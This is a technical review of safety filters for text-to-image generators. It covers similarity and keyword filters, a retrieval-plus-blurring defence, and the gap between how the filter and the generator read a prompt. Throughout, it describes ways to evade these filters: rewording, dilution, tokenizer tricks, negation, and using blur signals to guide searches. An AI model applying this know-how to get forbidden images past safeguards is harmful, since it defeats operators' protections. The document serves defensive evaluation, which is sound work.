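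They also object that existing filters can wrongly flag up to 99 percent of harmless pictures, citing *SafeGen* (2024), which presents a rival defence. But in that study's survey of 82 people, the tool with the unacceptable false-alarm rate was one that covers suspected nudity with a mosaic. Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which applies the pairwise rule to pictures, raised very few false alarms.

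### How the filter reaches a decision

The new filter works on the prompt before the generator starts:

1. CLIP's text encoder, left unchanged, turns the prompt into a single vector.
2. A small trained network reshapes that vector, so that harmful and harmless prompts lie further apart.
3. The filter searches a library of labelled prompts, reshaped in the same way, for the 11 nearest harmful examples and the 11 nearest harmless ones.
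4. It combines the similarities within each group into one number, which gives d₁ for the harmful group and d₂ for the harmless group.
5. A second small network takes d₁ and d₂ together and produces a safety score between 0 and 1. A cut-off on that score decides whether to flag the prompt.

Both networks learn from prompts labelled harmful or harmless. For a harmful prompt, the training of the reshaping network tries to reduce

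L = −log [ exp(−d₁/T) / (exp(−d₁/T) + exp(−d₂/T)) ],

where T is a constant and d₁ and d₂ are distances, so smaller means closer. (Zhang and colleagues call them distances throughout but compute them from cosine similarities.) L falls when the prompt moves towards its harmful neighbours or away from its harmless ones. For a harmless prompt, d₁ and d₂ change places.

This network starts from one vector for the whole prompt, so it can't recover a detail that CLIP has lost. Latent Guard works from all of the prompt's tokens. With either filter, an operator can add new entries without retraining.

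### Two prompts with the same highest score

Earlier examples included a reworded cat prompt and a harmless one, "an empty cat basket beside a fireplace", which both scored 0.29. No value of τ can block one and accept the other. Suppose the filter now retrieves three stored cat prompts and three stored harmless prompts for each, with these similarities:

| Prompt | Nearest cat examples | Average | Nearest harmless examples | Average |
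|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded cat prompt | 0.29, 0.28, 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.17, 0.15, 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Empty cat basket | 0.29, 0.14, 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.33, 0.31, 0.29 | 0.31 |

With τ = 0.30, a pairwise filter accepts both prompts because every similarity to a cat example is below the threshold. A filter that blocks a prompt when its first average exceeds its second would block the reworded cat prompt and accept the basket prompt.

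Zhang and colleagues describe a real prompt similar to the basket example. It was harmless, but its nearest neighbour was an explicit phrase because the two shared a word. A filter based only on that neighbour would have flagged the prompt, while the score based on 11 neighbours did not.

Comparing a prompt with its 11 nearest examples worked better than using only the nearest one, and also better than using 20 or more. For one explicit prompt, the similarities of the closest 11 examples ranged from 0.59 down to about 0.2. Examples beyond the 20th had similarities between 0.07 and 0.17, and had more to do with ordinary subjects than with the forbidden one.

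### How much the extra examples add

The arithmetic is closer to the pairwise rule than it looks. If the filter takes a plain average and all vectors have length 1, the average similarity between a prompt z and 11 examples is

(z · e₁ + … + z · e₁₁)/11 = z · m,

where m is the average of the 11 example vectors. Comparing a prompt with a set therefore amounts to comparing it with one averaged vector. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives z · (m₁ − m₂), which is another linear classifier, at least while the neighbours stay the same.

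The filter still has a decision boundary, which the second network can bend but not remove, so someone can still look for it by trying different wordings. The boundary may be further away, though. The reworded cat prompt's averages differ by 0.13. If m₁ − m₂ has length 1, the prompt's embedding must turn at least 7.5 degrees to reach the boundary, whereas the original cat prompt needed only 2.4 degrees to escape the pairwise filter.

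The filter compares a prompt with only the 11 nearest harmless prompts, so a reworded prompt has to resemble just a few harmless examples rather than harmless prompts in general. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead stored only harmful examples for a chatbot filter, because these formed a tight cluster while harmless requests varied widely.

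Dilution could move a prompt closer to the harmless examples. In the toy model from 2022, where all word vectors are at right angles, a prompt of n words that shares k words with a four-word example has a similarity of k/(2√n) to it. A long cat prompt might share only "cat" with the stored cat examples but share "armchair" and "fireplace" with a harmless one. Whatever the prompt's length, it would then be twice as similar to the harmless example as to the cat examples. The reshaping network has to correct this by giving "cat" more influence than "armchair" and "fireplace".

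The only evidence on length is indirect. Zhang and colleagues sorted explicit prompts by length and measured how well the resulting images matched them, using CLIP similarity multiplied by 100. With their method, the averages stayed between 16.8 and 17.3 for all lengths, compared with 25.4 to 27.6 without protection. But these prompts were captions of pornographic images, so the longer ones probably contained more explicit detail, whereas testing dilution would require adding harmless detail to a fixed request.

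### What the library has to contain

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier filter from Meta, shows how strongly such a comparison depends on the stored examples. It gave a language model each new prompt with the two nearest safe and two nearest unsafe examples. The team trained the model on CoPro, the dataset built for Latent Guard, and stored 7,050 examples from it for retrieval.

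The filter scored a perfect 1.000 on CoPro's own test prompts, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects the share of flagged prompts that are really unsafe as the filter catches more of the unsafe ones. On a mixture of I2P prompts and ordinary captions, the score fell to 0.229, where guessing would give about 0.16. Adding 1,691 examples from separate portions of that mixture and of another outside collection raised the score to 0.791 without any retraining.

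An operator can repair such a filter quickly after finding a gap, but it may do poorly until then. Zhang and colleagues describe their library only as curated prompts and don't give its size. If it included prompts from the same sources as their tests, their results would be better than an operator should expect on unfamiliar requests.

Chen and colleagues also swapped all the labels in their library, so that safe examples were marked unsafe and unsafe examples were marked safe. The filter then flagged 99.5 percent of the safe prompts but accepted only 12 percent of the unsafe ones. The language model also read the prompt itself, which is probably why similar examples marked safe were rarely enough to get an unsafe prompt through. The final network in *Disciplined Diffusion*, by contrast, receives only d₁ and d₂, so it has no other information with which to correct a misleading comparison.

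### Returning a blurred picture

Zhang and colleagues' second idea is to have the system draw the picture, blur the part that looks forbidden and return the rest. It avoids outright refusals because the searches described earlier depend on clear yes-or-no answers.

To find that part, the system averages the retrieved harmful examples into a reference vector, giving more weight to the closest ones. It divides the picture's internal representation into a grid of patches. Then it adds noise to one patch at a time, decodes the result and measures how far the picture's similarity to the reference falls. If noise over the cat's face lowers the similarity much more than noise over the sofa does, the cat's face is the part to blur.

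This description does not explain how the reference, which comes from the reshaped text space, can be compared with the picture's vector, which comes from CLIP's image encoder. The reshaping network learned only from text, and nothing in its training keeps its output comparable with image vectors.

The system also has to decide how large a fall is enough. It uses Otsu's method, a standard way of dividing values into a high group and a low group. For every possible division it computes

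a₀a₁(μ₀ − μ₁)²,

where a₀ and a₁ are the shares of patches in the two groups and μ₀ and μ₁ are the group averages, and it picks the division with the largest result. Suppose four patches produce falls of 0.06, 0.05, 0.01 and 0. Separating the top two from the others gives 0.000625, while each of the other divisions gives 0.0003, so the system blurs the top two.

With this rule, a false alarm still leads the system to blur part of a harmless picture. The falls in such a picture might be 0.004, 0.003, 0.001 and 0. All are tiny, but Otsu's method again separates the top two, and the system blurs half of the picture. The method finds the best division between high and low values but does not check whether the high ones are large enough to matter.

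### What the blur gives away

Users can still tell whether the filter flagged a prompt by checking the picture for a blurred patch. A program would have to detect the blur and might confuse it with a softly focused background. Flagged requests also take longer, so the delay alone could reveal the filter's decision.

The blur can reveal more than a refusal does. Its position shows which part of the request triggered it, and a partly hidden cat shows how close the wording came to success. That graded signal can guide a search for wording that evades the filter better than a plain refusal can. Zhang and colleagues didn't run such a search against their system, so they didn't measure whether blurring makes one harder.

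The paper also describes the system's output inconsistently. The equations apply an ordinary blur to the selected region, but the discussion of sample pictures says the system doesn't produce blurred images and describes fully clothed figures in new compositions, which blurring couldn't create. A redrawn picture would reveal much less about the filter, but the published method doesn't explain how the system would make one.

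Other designs change the picture earlier. When *SafeGuider* flags a prompt, it searches for a change to the embedding that makes the picture safe but still relevant to the request, and the generator then uses the altered embedding. *SafeCtrl* (2025) is closer to the blurring approach because it detects harmful regions and suppresses them.

### The cost of drawing first

This system completes a provisional picture for every flagged prompt and then decodes one altered version per patch, which an ordinary prompt filter does not do. An 8-by-8 grid would need 64 extra decodings, each followed by a pass through CLIP's image encoder. Li and colleagues instead stopped flagged runs partway through.

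The paper's discussion section covers only the computation the filter requires. Zhang and colleagues say that the library search takes milliseconds, that one decoding takes much less computation than a full generation, and that only flagged prompts need the extra work. They call the added delay negligible, but also describe it as a small multiple of the time it takes to generate a picture. They expect almost no delay for harmless users, which is true only if the filter rarely flags harmless prompts.

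Drawing the picture first also means that a forbidden picture exists on the operator's computers, even if no user sees it, so blurring is no substitute for refusing when the material is illegal to create.

### Nudity removal

All four sets of adversarial prompts concerned sexual content, so the results don't cover violence or other subjects. One set had 931 prompts from I2P, and another had 56,000 captions of explicit images. The other two came from SneakyPrompt, one using ordinary words as replacements and the other using invented words.

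The main measure was the nudity removal rate. A detector called NudeNet counts exposed body parts in the pictures, and the rate is the percentage drop in that count compared with unprotected Stable Diffusion.

| Method | SneakyPrompt, ordinary words | SneakyPrompt, invented words | I2P | Explicit captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 71.2% | 71.4% | 74.7% | 72.9% |
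| SafeGen | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.7% | 99.4% |
| Disciplined Diffusion | 99.5% | 98.4% | 96.7% | 99.7% |

The advantage is large over the safety checker but only 0.3 to 4 percentage points over SafeGen, which retrains part of the generator to obscure nudity whatever the prompt. The figures for SafeGen and the safety checker exactly match those published in *SafeGen*, so Zhang and colleagues apparently took them from there. Small differences in setup between the two studies could explain some of the narrower gaps.

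Counting body parts also favours a method that blurs them, because a part counts as removed once the detector can no longer recognise it, even though a person may still see the picture as explicit. In the *SafeGen* survey, participants judged 46 percent of pictures explicit after the mosaic tool had covered the nudity it detected.

Zhang and colleagues also ran Stable Diffusion's safety checker on the final pictures, and it still judged 14 to 20 percent of them harmful, depending on the prompt set. They call this the bypass rate, but it is closer to an attack success rate because it depends on the picture. The checker makes mistakes, and it may flag a blurred picture that no longer shows anything explicit. Even so, the reported removal of 99.5 percent of nudity doesn't mean that 99.5 percent of attacks failed.

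### Results that don't fit together

The 14 to 20 percent comes from a test of five cut-offs for the safety score, from 0.05 to 0.25. The choice of cut-off made little difference. Averaged over the four prompt sets, the share of harmful pictures ranged from 17 to 20 percent, and the filter flagged 91 to 99 percent of prompts at every setting.

The direction of the score is confusing, as it is in the paper's formula for the pairwise rule. The paper defines a high score as harmless and has the filter flag scores below the cut-off, so raising the cut-off should flag more prompts. In the results it flagged fewer, with the share of I2P prompts flagged falling from 98 to 91 percent. The experiment apparently used a score that is high for harmful prompts. If so, the default cut-off of 0.05 is the strictest of the five settings, and the filter flags a prompt even when its harm score is low.

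At that setting, it flagged 94 percent of the explicit captions and 98 or 99 percent of the other sets. Refusing the flagged prompts would have left at most 1 to 6 percent that could produce a forbidden picture, whereas blurring left 14 to 20 percent. On these figures, the filter recognised nearly all the harmful prompts, but blurring still let many forbidden pictures through.

Another experiment in the same paper points the other way. Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system and measured nudity removal on SneakyPrompt prompts:

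| Version | Nudity removed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 92.8% |
| Without the reshaping network | 83.2% |
| Comparison only, refusing flagged prompts | 74.5% |
| Blurring only, applied to every prompt | 65.2% |

The paper attributes the 74.5 percent to prompts that the comparison missed and let through untouched. But if the comparison missed only 1 or 2 percent of the prompts, those prompts would have to account for a quarter of all the nudity, roughly 13 to 25 times their share of the prompts. The result for blurring alone is just as puzzling. The full system already blurs 98 or 99 percent of these pictures, so blurring all of them should give nearly the same result, unless this version lacked the retrieved examples that show it what to look for.

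The full system's score in this experiment also differs from the 99.5 percent reported in the main results, although the prompt sets don't seem to differ. Zhang and colleagues say that this experiment used the same sampling as an earlier one on SneakyPrompt, in which the system also scored 99.5 percent. Their abbreviations for the two SneakyPrompt sets change between tables, but confusing the two sets wouldn't explain the gap, because the system scored 98.4 percent on the other set.

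The 92.8 percent figure comes with a score of 17.79 for how well the pictures matched the explicit prompts. *SafeGen* reports the same two numbers for its own method, on a sample of 200 SneakyPrompt prompts. The most likely explanation is a copying error. Until someone repeats the experiment, the 92.8 percent figure is weak evidence about how much each part contributes.

### What the tests leave out

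The SneakyPrompt sets are a fixed test, although Zhang and colleagues present them as a test against adaptive attackers. The prompts came from earlier searches against other defences, and nobody optimised them to look less like the stored harmful examples or more like the harmless ones, so the results may overstate how well the filter works, as with Latent Guard. The researchers also chose the cut-off and the number of neighbours using the same prompts they report results on.

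The closest thing to an adaptive test of stored examples comes from work on chatbots. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that compares each request with a library of known attacks, then examines it in other ways. The researchers repeatedly replaced words in attacks with synonyms to make them less similar to the stored ones. More attacks then got past the comparison, so rewording can evade a comparison with examples too. The defence as a whole still caught at least as many attacks as before, because a separate check made up for those the comparison missed.

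The comparison also omits pairwise prompt filters, such as raw CLIP with a threshold and Latent Guard. It includes the checker on finished pictures and several ways of retraining or steering the generator. The main evidence that sets work better than single comparisons is therefore that the same system did better with 11 neighbours than with one.

The most serious gap for an operator is that the researchers don't report a false-alarm rate. They tested cut-offs only on harmful prompts, and for harmless captions they report two measures of picture quality but not how many prompts the filter flagged. The match between pictures and text averaged 24.45, compared with 24.56 for unprotected Stable Diffusion, and LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, was 0.78 for both, so the system can't have ruined most of the pictures.

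The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how many harmless pictures the system blurred. Blurring all of them lowered the text match by 0.96, to 23.60, while the full system lowered it by 0.11. If the loss is proportional to the number of pictures blurred, the system blurred about 11 percent of them. But the paper's text gives 24.4 where the table has 23.60, and with that value the estimate becomes 69 percent.

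Other studies directly measure how often safeguards disturb harmless outputs. Participants in the *SafeGen* survey reviewed 1,500 pictures made from harmless prompts and judged that the method had wrongly altered fewer than 1.4 percent of them. *InGuard* (2026), which presents a safeguard inside the generator, reports a "benign disturbance rate" alongside its safety rate.

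## When the filter and the image generator read a prompt differently

Raw CLIP, Latent Guard and the comparison with sets of examples compute their scores differently, but in each case one part of the system scores the prompt and another generates the image. The two parts often have different vocabularies and encoders, and developers train them for different goals. A rewording can therefore change the filter's score a lot and the image very little, or the reverse, whatever formula the filter uses.

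Wanguang Li, Zhaoxin Wang and Handing Wang (2026) call this mismatch the filter-generator discrepancy in *Mind the Gap*, from August 2026. (The 2022 paper on crowded embeddings has the same main title.) Let A_F(x, c) be how recognisable a concept c is to the filter in a prompt x, and A_G(x, c) how recognisable it is to the generator. A rewording x′ exploits the discrepancy if

A_F(x′, c) ≪ A_F(x, c) and A_G(x′, c) ≈ A_G(x, c).

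In words, the rewording makes the concept much harder for the filter to recognise but hardly any harder for the generator. Replacing "cat" with "teapot" meets the first condition but not the second. The first condition is stricter than necessary for a filter with a threshold, since the cat prompt's score in the earlier examples only had to fall from 0.34 to 0.29.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MacPrompt*, similarly found that prompts can be far apart as text while their images stay alike.

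The two conditions describe a successful evasion, but explaining why it works requires identifying how the filter and the generator process the same words differently.

### How each splits up a rare word

The filter and the image generator both start by splitting the prompt into tokens. A common word such as "cat" usually has its own token, while a rare word has to be built from smaller pieces. According to Li, Wang and Wang, filters based on BERT, an older language model, replace a word outside their vocabulary with a single "unknown" marker, which discards its spelling. The generator uses CLIP's tokenizer, which has no such marker and can always fall back on bytes, the units in which computers store characters, so it receives fragments that may still resemble the original word.

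The generator still may not produce a cat, because the fragments may mean nothing to it or may suggest something else. A filter that uses CLIP's own tokenizer doesn't have this problem. With a BERT-based filter, an operator could check prompts more closely when they contain the "unknown" marker, but some harmless prompts would also need the extra check, such as ones with emoji.

### Word order and negation in CLIP

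The second difference concerns sentences, because CLIP's similarity score depends heavily on which words appear and much less on how they fit together. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested this by giving CLIP a picture and two captions that differed only in the arrangement of the words, as "a cat behind a tree" and "a tree behind a cat" do. CLIP gave the correct caption the higher score in 63 percent of cases, and in 62 percent when the captions swapped the properties of two objects. Guessing would give 50 percent. In a harder test with five orderings of the same caption, CLIP chose the correct one 46 percent of the time on one dataset and 59 percent on another, where guessing would give 20 percent.

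The researchers trace this to CLIP's training, which rewards the model for picking out each picture's caption from among many others. The other captions usually describe quite different pictures, so the model can usually find the right one from its words, whatever their order. When the researchers shuffled the words of every caption in a standard search test, most models did only slightly worse. Further training with rearranged captions as wrong answers reduced the weakness, raising CLIP's score from 63 to 81 percent on the first test and from 46 to 86 percent on the five orderings.

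Negation is harder still for CLIP. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose the correct description of a picture from four. The best CLIP version was right 39 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. On one dataset, CLIP was right 82 percent of the time when the correct description said what the picture contained, but only 3 percent when it said what was missing.

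A score of 3 percent is far worse than guessing, so CLIP's errors were systematic. It often picked a sentence that named something in the picture, even if that thing was negated. Larger versions did no better. One likely cause is that negation is rare in the training data, occurring in at most 0.7 percent of captions according to *Not Just What's There* (2026).

The effect of this weakness on a filter depends on what the generator does. A pairwise filter on CLIP embeddings would give "a sofa with no cat" nearly the same score as "a sofa with a cat", and would probably block both. Judged by the text, blocking the first is a false alarm. But if the generator also ignores "no", the picture will contain a cat, and the block will have been correct by accident. A filter based on a language model is more likely to interpret the sentence correctly and accept it, so improving only the filter's understanding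 of language can widen the gap between its interpretation of a prompt and the generator's.

### Generators that draw what the prompt rules out

Newer generators still have this problem. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, compared pictures from ordinary prompts with pictures from negated versions of the same prompts. People who checked 600 pairs from two recent models, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, found the excluded thing or property in 87.3 percent of the pictures from negated prompts.

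Commercial models did only slightly better in absolute terms. The researchers used an automatic score, where 1 means a generator always drew the concept when asked and always left it out when told to. On identical prompts, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and three open models averaged 0.027. These scores probably understate how often the models succeed, since people counted more successes than the automatic method did.

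A negated prompt could also fail simply because it is complicated. To separate this effect from that of negation, *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) matched positive and negated prompts by the number of objects they named. Nine of eleven generator configurations did worse on one negated statement than on one positive statement, by 22.7 percentage points on average. Of all the statements that the pictures failed to satisfy, 41.5 percent failed because the generator drew what the prompt had excluded.

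Neither study used forbidden content, so these rates don't predict how often a negated request would defeat a safety filter. The studies do show that a harmless prompt can lead to a forbidden picture. If someone innocently asks for "an empty sofa, no cats", the filter correctly accepts the text, but the picture may still contain a cat.

### If the filter uses the generator's own encoder

One possible remedy is to build the filter on the generator's text encoder, as Latent Guard does. The filter and the generator then split words the same way and start from the same vectors. A rewording evades the filter only if it changes those vectors in a way that affects the filter more than the picture.

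This is still possible, because two networks can use different information from the same vectors. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained simple classifiers to identify which property belonged to which object from CLIP's text embeddings. The classifiers were right at least 99 percent of the time, even on combinations absent from their training data. But cosine similarity between descriptions and pictures identified the correct description only 50 to 56 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The text embeddings contained the information, but the cosine scores barely reflected it. A generator that works from the full table of token vectors may therefore rely on details that have almost no effect on a cosine filter.

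The geometry from the earlier sections suggests how closely the filter and the generator would have to agree. Suppose the direction that lowers the filter's score fastest is at an angle θ to the direction that removes the cat from the picture fastest. A small move of the embedding at right angles to the second direction leaves the cat in place, and the best such move lowers the score sin θ times as fast as a move directly away from "cat". If θ is 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, and the cat prompt that had to turn 2.4 degrees to escape the filter has to turn about 4.7 degrees. If θ is 10 degrees, it has to turn about 12 degrees. Sharing an encoder doesn't make θ zero, because θ depends on what the filter and the generator do with the encoder's output.

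Changing the encoder also does little if the generator can't use the extra information. Elfatairy and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a text encoder trained to handle negation, and overall accuracy rose only from 14.5 to 14.9 percent. The two versions ran with different settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect.

Li, Wang and Wang suggest aligning the representations of the filter and the generator, or coordinating protection across the whole system. They didn't test either idea, and neither of the filters in their main experiment used the generator's encoder.

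### Passing the filter and getting the picture

Their experiment measures the two halves of the condition separately. It used 150 unsafe prompts and six systems, each pairing one of two prompt filters with one of three versions of Stable Diffusion. One filter, DistilBert-NSFW, is a small trained classifier, and the other, ShieldGemma, is a language model. Neither is a pairwise similarity filter, so the results support the general explanation but don't show how large the discrepancy is for a cosine score. The test was fixed, meaning that the researchers made the prompts without sending any to the systems under test.

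The table shows the share of the 150 reworded prompts that passed the filter, and the share that both passed and produced an unsafe picture. There was one picture per prompt, and two automatic classifiers, MHSC and Q16, judged the pictures.

| Filter | Generator | Passed the filter | Unsafe picture (MHSC) | Unsafe picture (Q16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBert-NSFW | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 75.3% | 42.7% | 44.0% |
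| DistilBert-NSFW | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 75.3% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| DistilBert-NSFW | SDXL | 75.3% | 18.7% | 30.0% |
| ShieldGemma | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 49.3% | 26.0% | 24.7% |
| ShieldGemma | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 49.3% | 15.3% | 16.0% |
| ShieldGemma | SDXL | 49.3% | 13.3% | 17.3% |
| Average | | 62.3% | 23.6% | 26.0% |

In the first three rows, the same 113 prompts passed the same filter and only the generator changed, yet the attack success rate, as measured by MHSC, ranged from 18.7 to 42.7 percent. The bypass rate alone, 75.3 percent, would not show this difference.

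The paper's headline averages, 29.2 percent by MHSC and 33.3 percent by Q16, are higher than the rates for one picture because each prompt is used to generate four pictures and counts as a success if at least one is unsafe. This is a reasonable measure of what a persistent user could obtain, but it isn't comparable with the one-picture rates. The single picture also doesn't always seem to be one of the four. If it were, the success rate with four pictures couldn't be lower than with one, but for one of the older methods in the comparison it falls from 13.3 percent to 12.0 percent.

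Ranking methods by bypass rate can also give the wrong order. An older method got 59.3 percent of its prompts past ShieldGemma, ten points more than the new one, but only 9 to 11 percent led to a picture that MHSC classified as unsafe. The rewording had apparently removed much of what the generator needed to produce one. On GPT-image-2, an OpenAI service with undisclosed safety checks, every prompt from another method passed, but with one picture per prompt, MHSC classified none of the pictures as unsafe.

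The researchers tested whether the discrepancy itself was useful by removing the steps that selected rewordings for it. The average bypass rate fell from 62.3 to 52.3 percent, and the success rate with one picture, as measured by MHSC, fell from 23.6 to 17.5 percent. Selecting for the discrepancy helped, but most of the success remained without it. The rest of the method still looked for prompts that were likely to pass a filter and kept their original meaning, so this comparison can't show how much of the success depends on the discrepancy as a whole.

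The main results also omit the share of original prompts that produce an unsafe picture when there is no filter. Without this baseline, we can't tell whether a low success rate means that the rewording lost the forbidden content or that the generator rarely drew it even from the original prompts.

Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* that some image generators produce garbled pictures or print the prompt as text when the language is informal or complicated. Given 50 unsafe prompts of this kind, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged pictures 80 percent of the time. The rate was 75.5 percent for harmless versions of the same prompts, so the unsafe words weren't the main cause. Five newer models that combine language understanding and image generation produced damaged pictures at most 5.5 percent of the time. An automatic judge classed 99.4 percent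 of the damaged pictures from unsafe prompts as safe.

A low attack success rate may therefore reflect a weak generator instead of a good filter. On one set of long, detailed unsafe prompts, two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced unsafe pictures 20 and 28 percent of the time, compared with 30 to 61 percent for five newer models. Given the same prompts in Chinese, the Stable Diffusion models produced no unsafe pictures, while the newer models produced them up to 24 percent of the time. An operator who upgrades the generator but keeps the old filter could get more forbidden pictures even though the filter accepts the same prompts as before.

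### How far to trust the automatic judges

All these success rates depend on how a classifier labels the pictures. Of the same 113 pictures from SDXL behind the DistilBert-NSFW filter, MHSC labeled 28 unsafe and Q16 labeled 45, so their labels differed on at least 17.

Q16 was a poor choice for most of this test, because 120 of the 150 prompts asked for adult content and Q16 isn't designed to detect sexual images (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024, *UnsafeBench*). MHSC is better suited to those prompts. On AI-generated pictures, it had an F1 score of 0.815 for sexual content, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. It scored only 0.533 for violence and 0.225 for hate, so it is less reliable on the other 30 prompts, which included those subjects.

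Leng and colleagues compared several automated judges with human labels on 400 generated pictures. One, apparently the same classifier as MHSC, agreed with the labels on 73.5 percent of the pictures. OpenAI's moderation service agreed on 89.2 percent, and Stable Diffusion's safety checker on 59.0 percent. The checker probably scored low partly because it covers only sexual content, while the labels covered more. Its low score is still another reason for caution about the share of harmful pictures that Zhang and colleagues measured with it.

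An agreement of 73.5 percent makes the measured success rates uncertain. If MHSC were wrong just as often on the 113 pictures from SDXL, about 30 of its labels would be wrong. All 28 pictures it flagged could then be false alarms, or as many as 58 pictures could be unsafe, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 39 percent of the 150 prompts. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, where MHSC flagged 64 pictures, the range would be 23 to 63 percent. These are extreme cases, because errors in the two directions usually cancel out to some extent. The error rate on these particular pictures is unknown.

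False alarms matter more when a prompt counts as a successful attack if the judge flags any of its four pictures. If the judge wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless pictures, and its mistakes are independent, then 18.5 percent of prompts that produce four harmless pictures will still count as successful attacks.

Other studies report better, though still imperfect, agreement with people. In *ShieldCLIP* (2026), automatic safety labels matched human judgments for 86 percent of captions and 81 percent of pictures in a sample of 1,000 generated pairs. People also disagree with one another. The annotators for *UnsafeBench* reached an agreement score of 0.47, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some pictures have no clear correct label, so no classifier could match every person.

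The judges are more useful for comparisons than for absolute rates. If the same judge examines pictures from the same generator, its errors should affect two filters in roughly the same way, so a large measured difference between the filters is probably real. Comparisons between generators are less reliable, because a judge may handle one model's style better than another's. MHSC's count was lower for SDXL than for Stable Diffusion 3.5, but Q16's count was higher, so the experiment doesn't show which generator preserved more of the forbidden content. To find out, people would have to label a sample of pictures from each.

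## What keyword and similarity filters can be relied on for

Word lists and similarity filters catch many requests that name a forbidden thing but miss many that describe it in other words, though the exact success rates are uncertain. An operator can use them against direct requests but needs other safeguards against people who rephrase.

### The case for a cheap first check

Some people who want a forbidden picture of a cat will type "cat", and some of them will give up when the filter blocks it. The CoPro tests showed that a word list does about as well as a trained filter on requests like these.

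A fast check also needs little hardware, even on a large service. Suppose a service handles 4 billion requests a week and each graphics card checks one at a time. A check that takes a millisecond, like Latent Guard's, would need about seven cards. The language model in the same tests took 0.383 seconds per prompt, so it would need about 2,500.

Operators can also update a list the same day they discover a problem, without retraining a classifier or a generator. The new entry won't cover every wording, but it can stop a prompt that people are already sharing.

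A first check also reduces the work left for the slower checks, but only slightly when few requests are forbidden. Suppose that 10,000 of a million requests are for cats, and 7,000 of those use the word "cat". A keyword list that catches 90 percent of those 7,000 would block 6,300 requests, so the generator would never have to draw them. But the slower checks would still have to examine the other 993,700, so their workload would fall by less than 1 percent. The operator could let low-scoring prompts skip the slower checks, but successfully reworded prompts also score low, so they would skip those checks too.

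If a later check misses 5 percent of the forbidden requests it receives, the list reduces the number that get through from 500 to 185. The actual reduction is probably smaller, because a good later check would rarely miss a request that contains the word "cat".

### The case against relying on them

The search in SneakyPrompt needed a program and often a dozen or more attempts, but people can also evade safeguards without a program. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, April 2026) tested rewordings that ordinary users could write, with no automated search and no access to the model. The study covered Gemini, Qwen 2, Sora and Stable Diffusion 1.4, and found attack success rates of up to 74.47 percent.

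That figure is a maximum, so it doesn't describe a typical system or a typical rewording. The study also compared its rewordings with automated methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, making four pictures per prompt and counting a success if at least one was forbidden and passed the checks. The best kind of ordinary rephrasing succeeded for 71.5 percent of prompts, averaged over three automatic checkers, and the best automated method for 86.56 percent, so most of the success didn't require automation. The checkers included Q16 and MHSC, whose errors make both figures uncertain.

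One approach in the study hides the forbidden detail in a long, ordinary description. This is essentially the dilution that Rando and colleagues found in 2022, and it still works on some systems.

An operator also can't tell from the filter's logs how many forbidden requests get through. A forbidden request that passes looks the same in the logs as a harmless one, so a drop in blocks could mean that fewer people are asking for cats or that more have learned to rephrase.

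### What the alternatives examine

Other safeguards differ mainly in which part of the process they examine or change. The table compares them with keyword and similarity filters, again with "cat" as the forbidden concept.

| Safeguard | What it examines or changes | When a cat may still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword blocklist | The spelling of the prompt | The prompt contains no listed word |
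| Similarity filter | The prompt's embedding | The score falls below τ |
| Back-translation | Text reconstructed from the embedding | The reconstructed text also avoids naming the cat |
| Language model | The meaning of the prompt | The generator draws something the prompt didn't ask for |
| Altered text encoder | The embedding that the generator receives | The new embedding still leads to a cat |
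| Check with two concepts | The finished picture | The picture scores closer to the permitted concept |
| Steering | The generator's activity while it draws | The cat forms through activity that the method doesn't monitor |

**Back-translation.** In *GuardT2I*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to turn the prompt's embedding back into ordinary text. The filter checks that text for forbidden words and compares it with what the user typed. If a nonsense word had nearly the same embedding as "cat", the reconstructed text would probably contain "cat", and the mismatch with the typed prompt would be a second warning. In the researchers' tests, the filter detected adversarial prompts better than moderation services from OpenAI and Microsoft.

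The method helps less when the prompt is an ordinary description that never names the cat, because an accurate reconstruction won't name it either. *AEGIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to prompt guards in general, including GuardT2I. The paper studies "visual synonyms", the prompts for look-alikes that OpenAI described in 2022.

A language model can recognise that "a small animal that purrs and chases mice" is probably a cat, but using one to filter requests causes more false alarms. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes a test of the image generator built into the GPT-4o chat model. OpenAI reran thousands of conversations in which testers had tried to get forbidden pictures. With blocks on prompts and pictures alone, 4.5 percent of the results broke the rules. When the chat model could also refuse requests, this fell to 2.9 percent, but the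 share of permitted requests that the system refused rose from 5.9 to 14.4 percent.

The extra layer removed about a third of the violations but more than doubled the false alarms. The permitted requests came from people probing the rules, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. Language models still miss some rewordings, as ShieldGemma did in the tests by Li, Wang and Wang.

In *Distorting Embedding Space for Safety*, Ahn and Jung (2025) retrained the text encoder so that unsafe prompts produce embeddings close to those of safe prompts, while safe prompts keep roughly the embeddings they had. If cats were the unsafe concept, for example, a request for a cat might reach the generator as something close to a request for a dog. The method has no threshold, returns no refusals and adds no time per picture. Ahn and Jung found it more robust than earlier defences.

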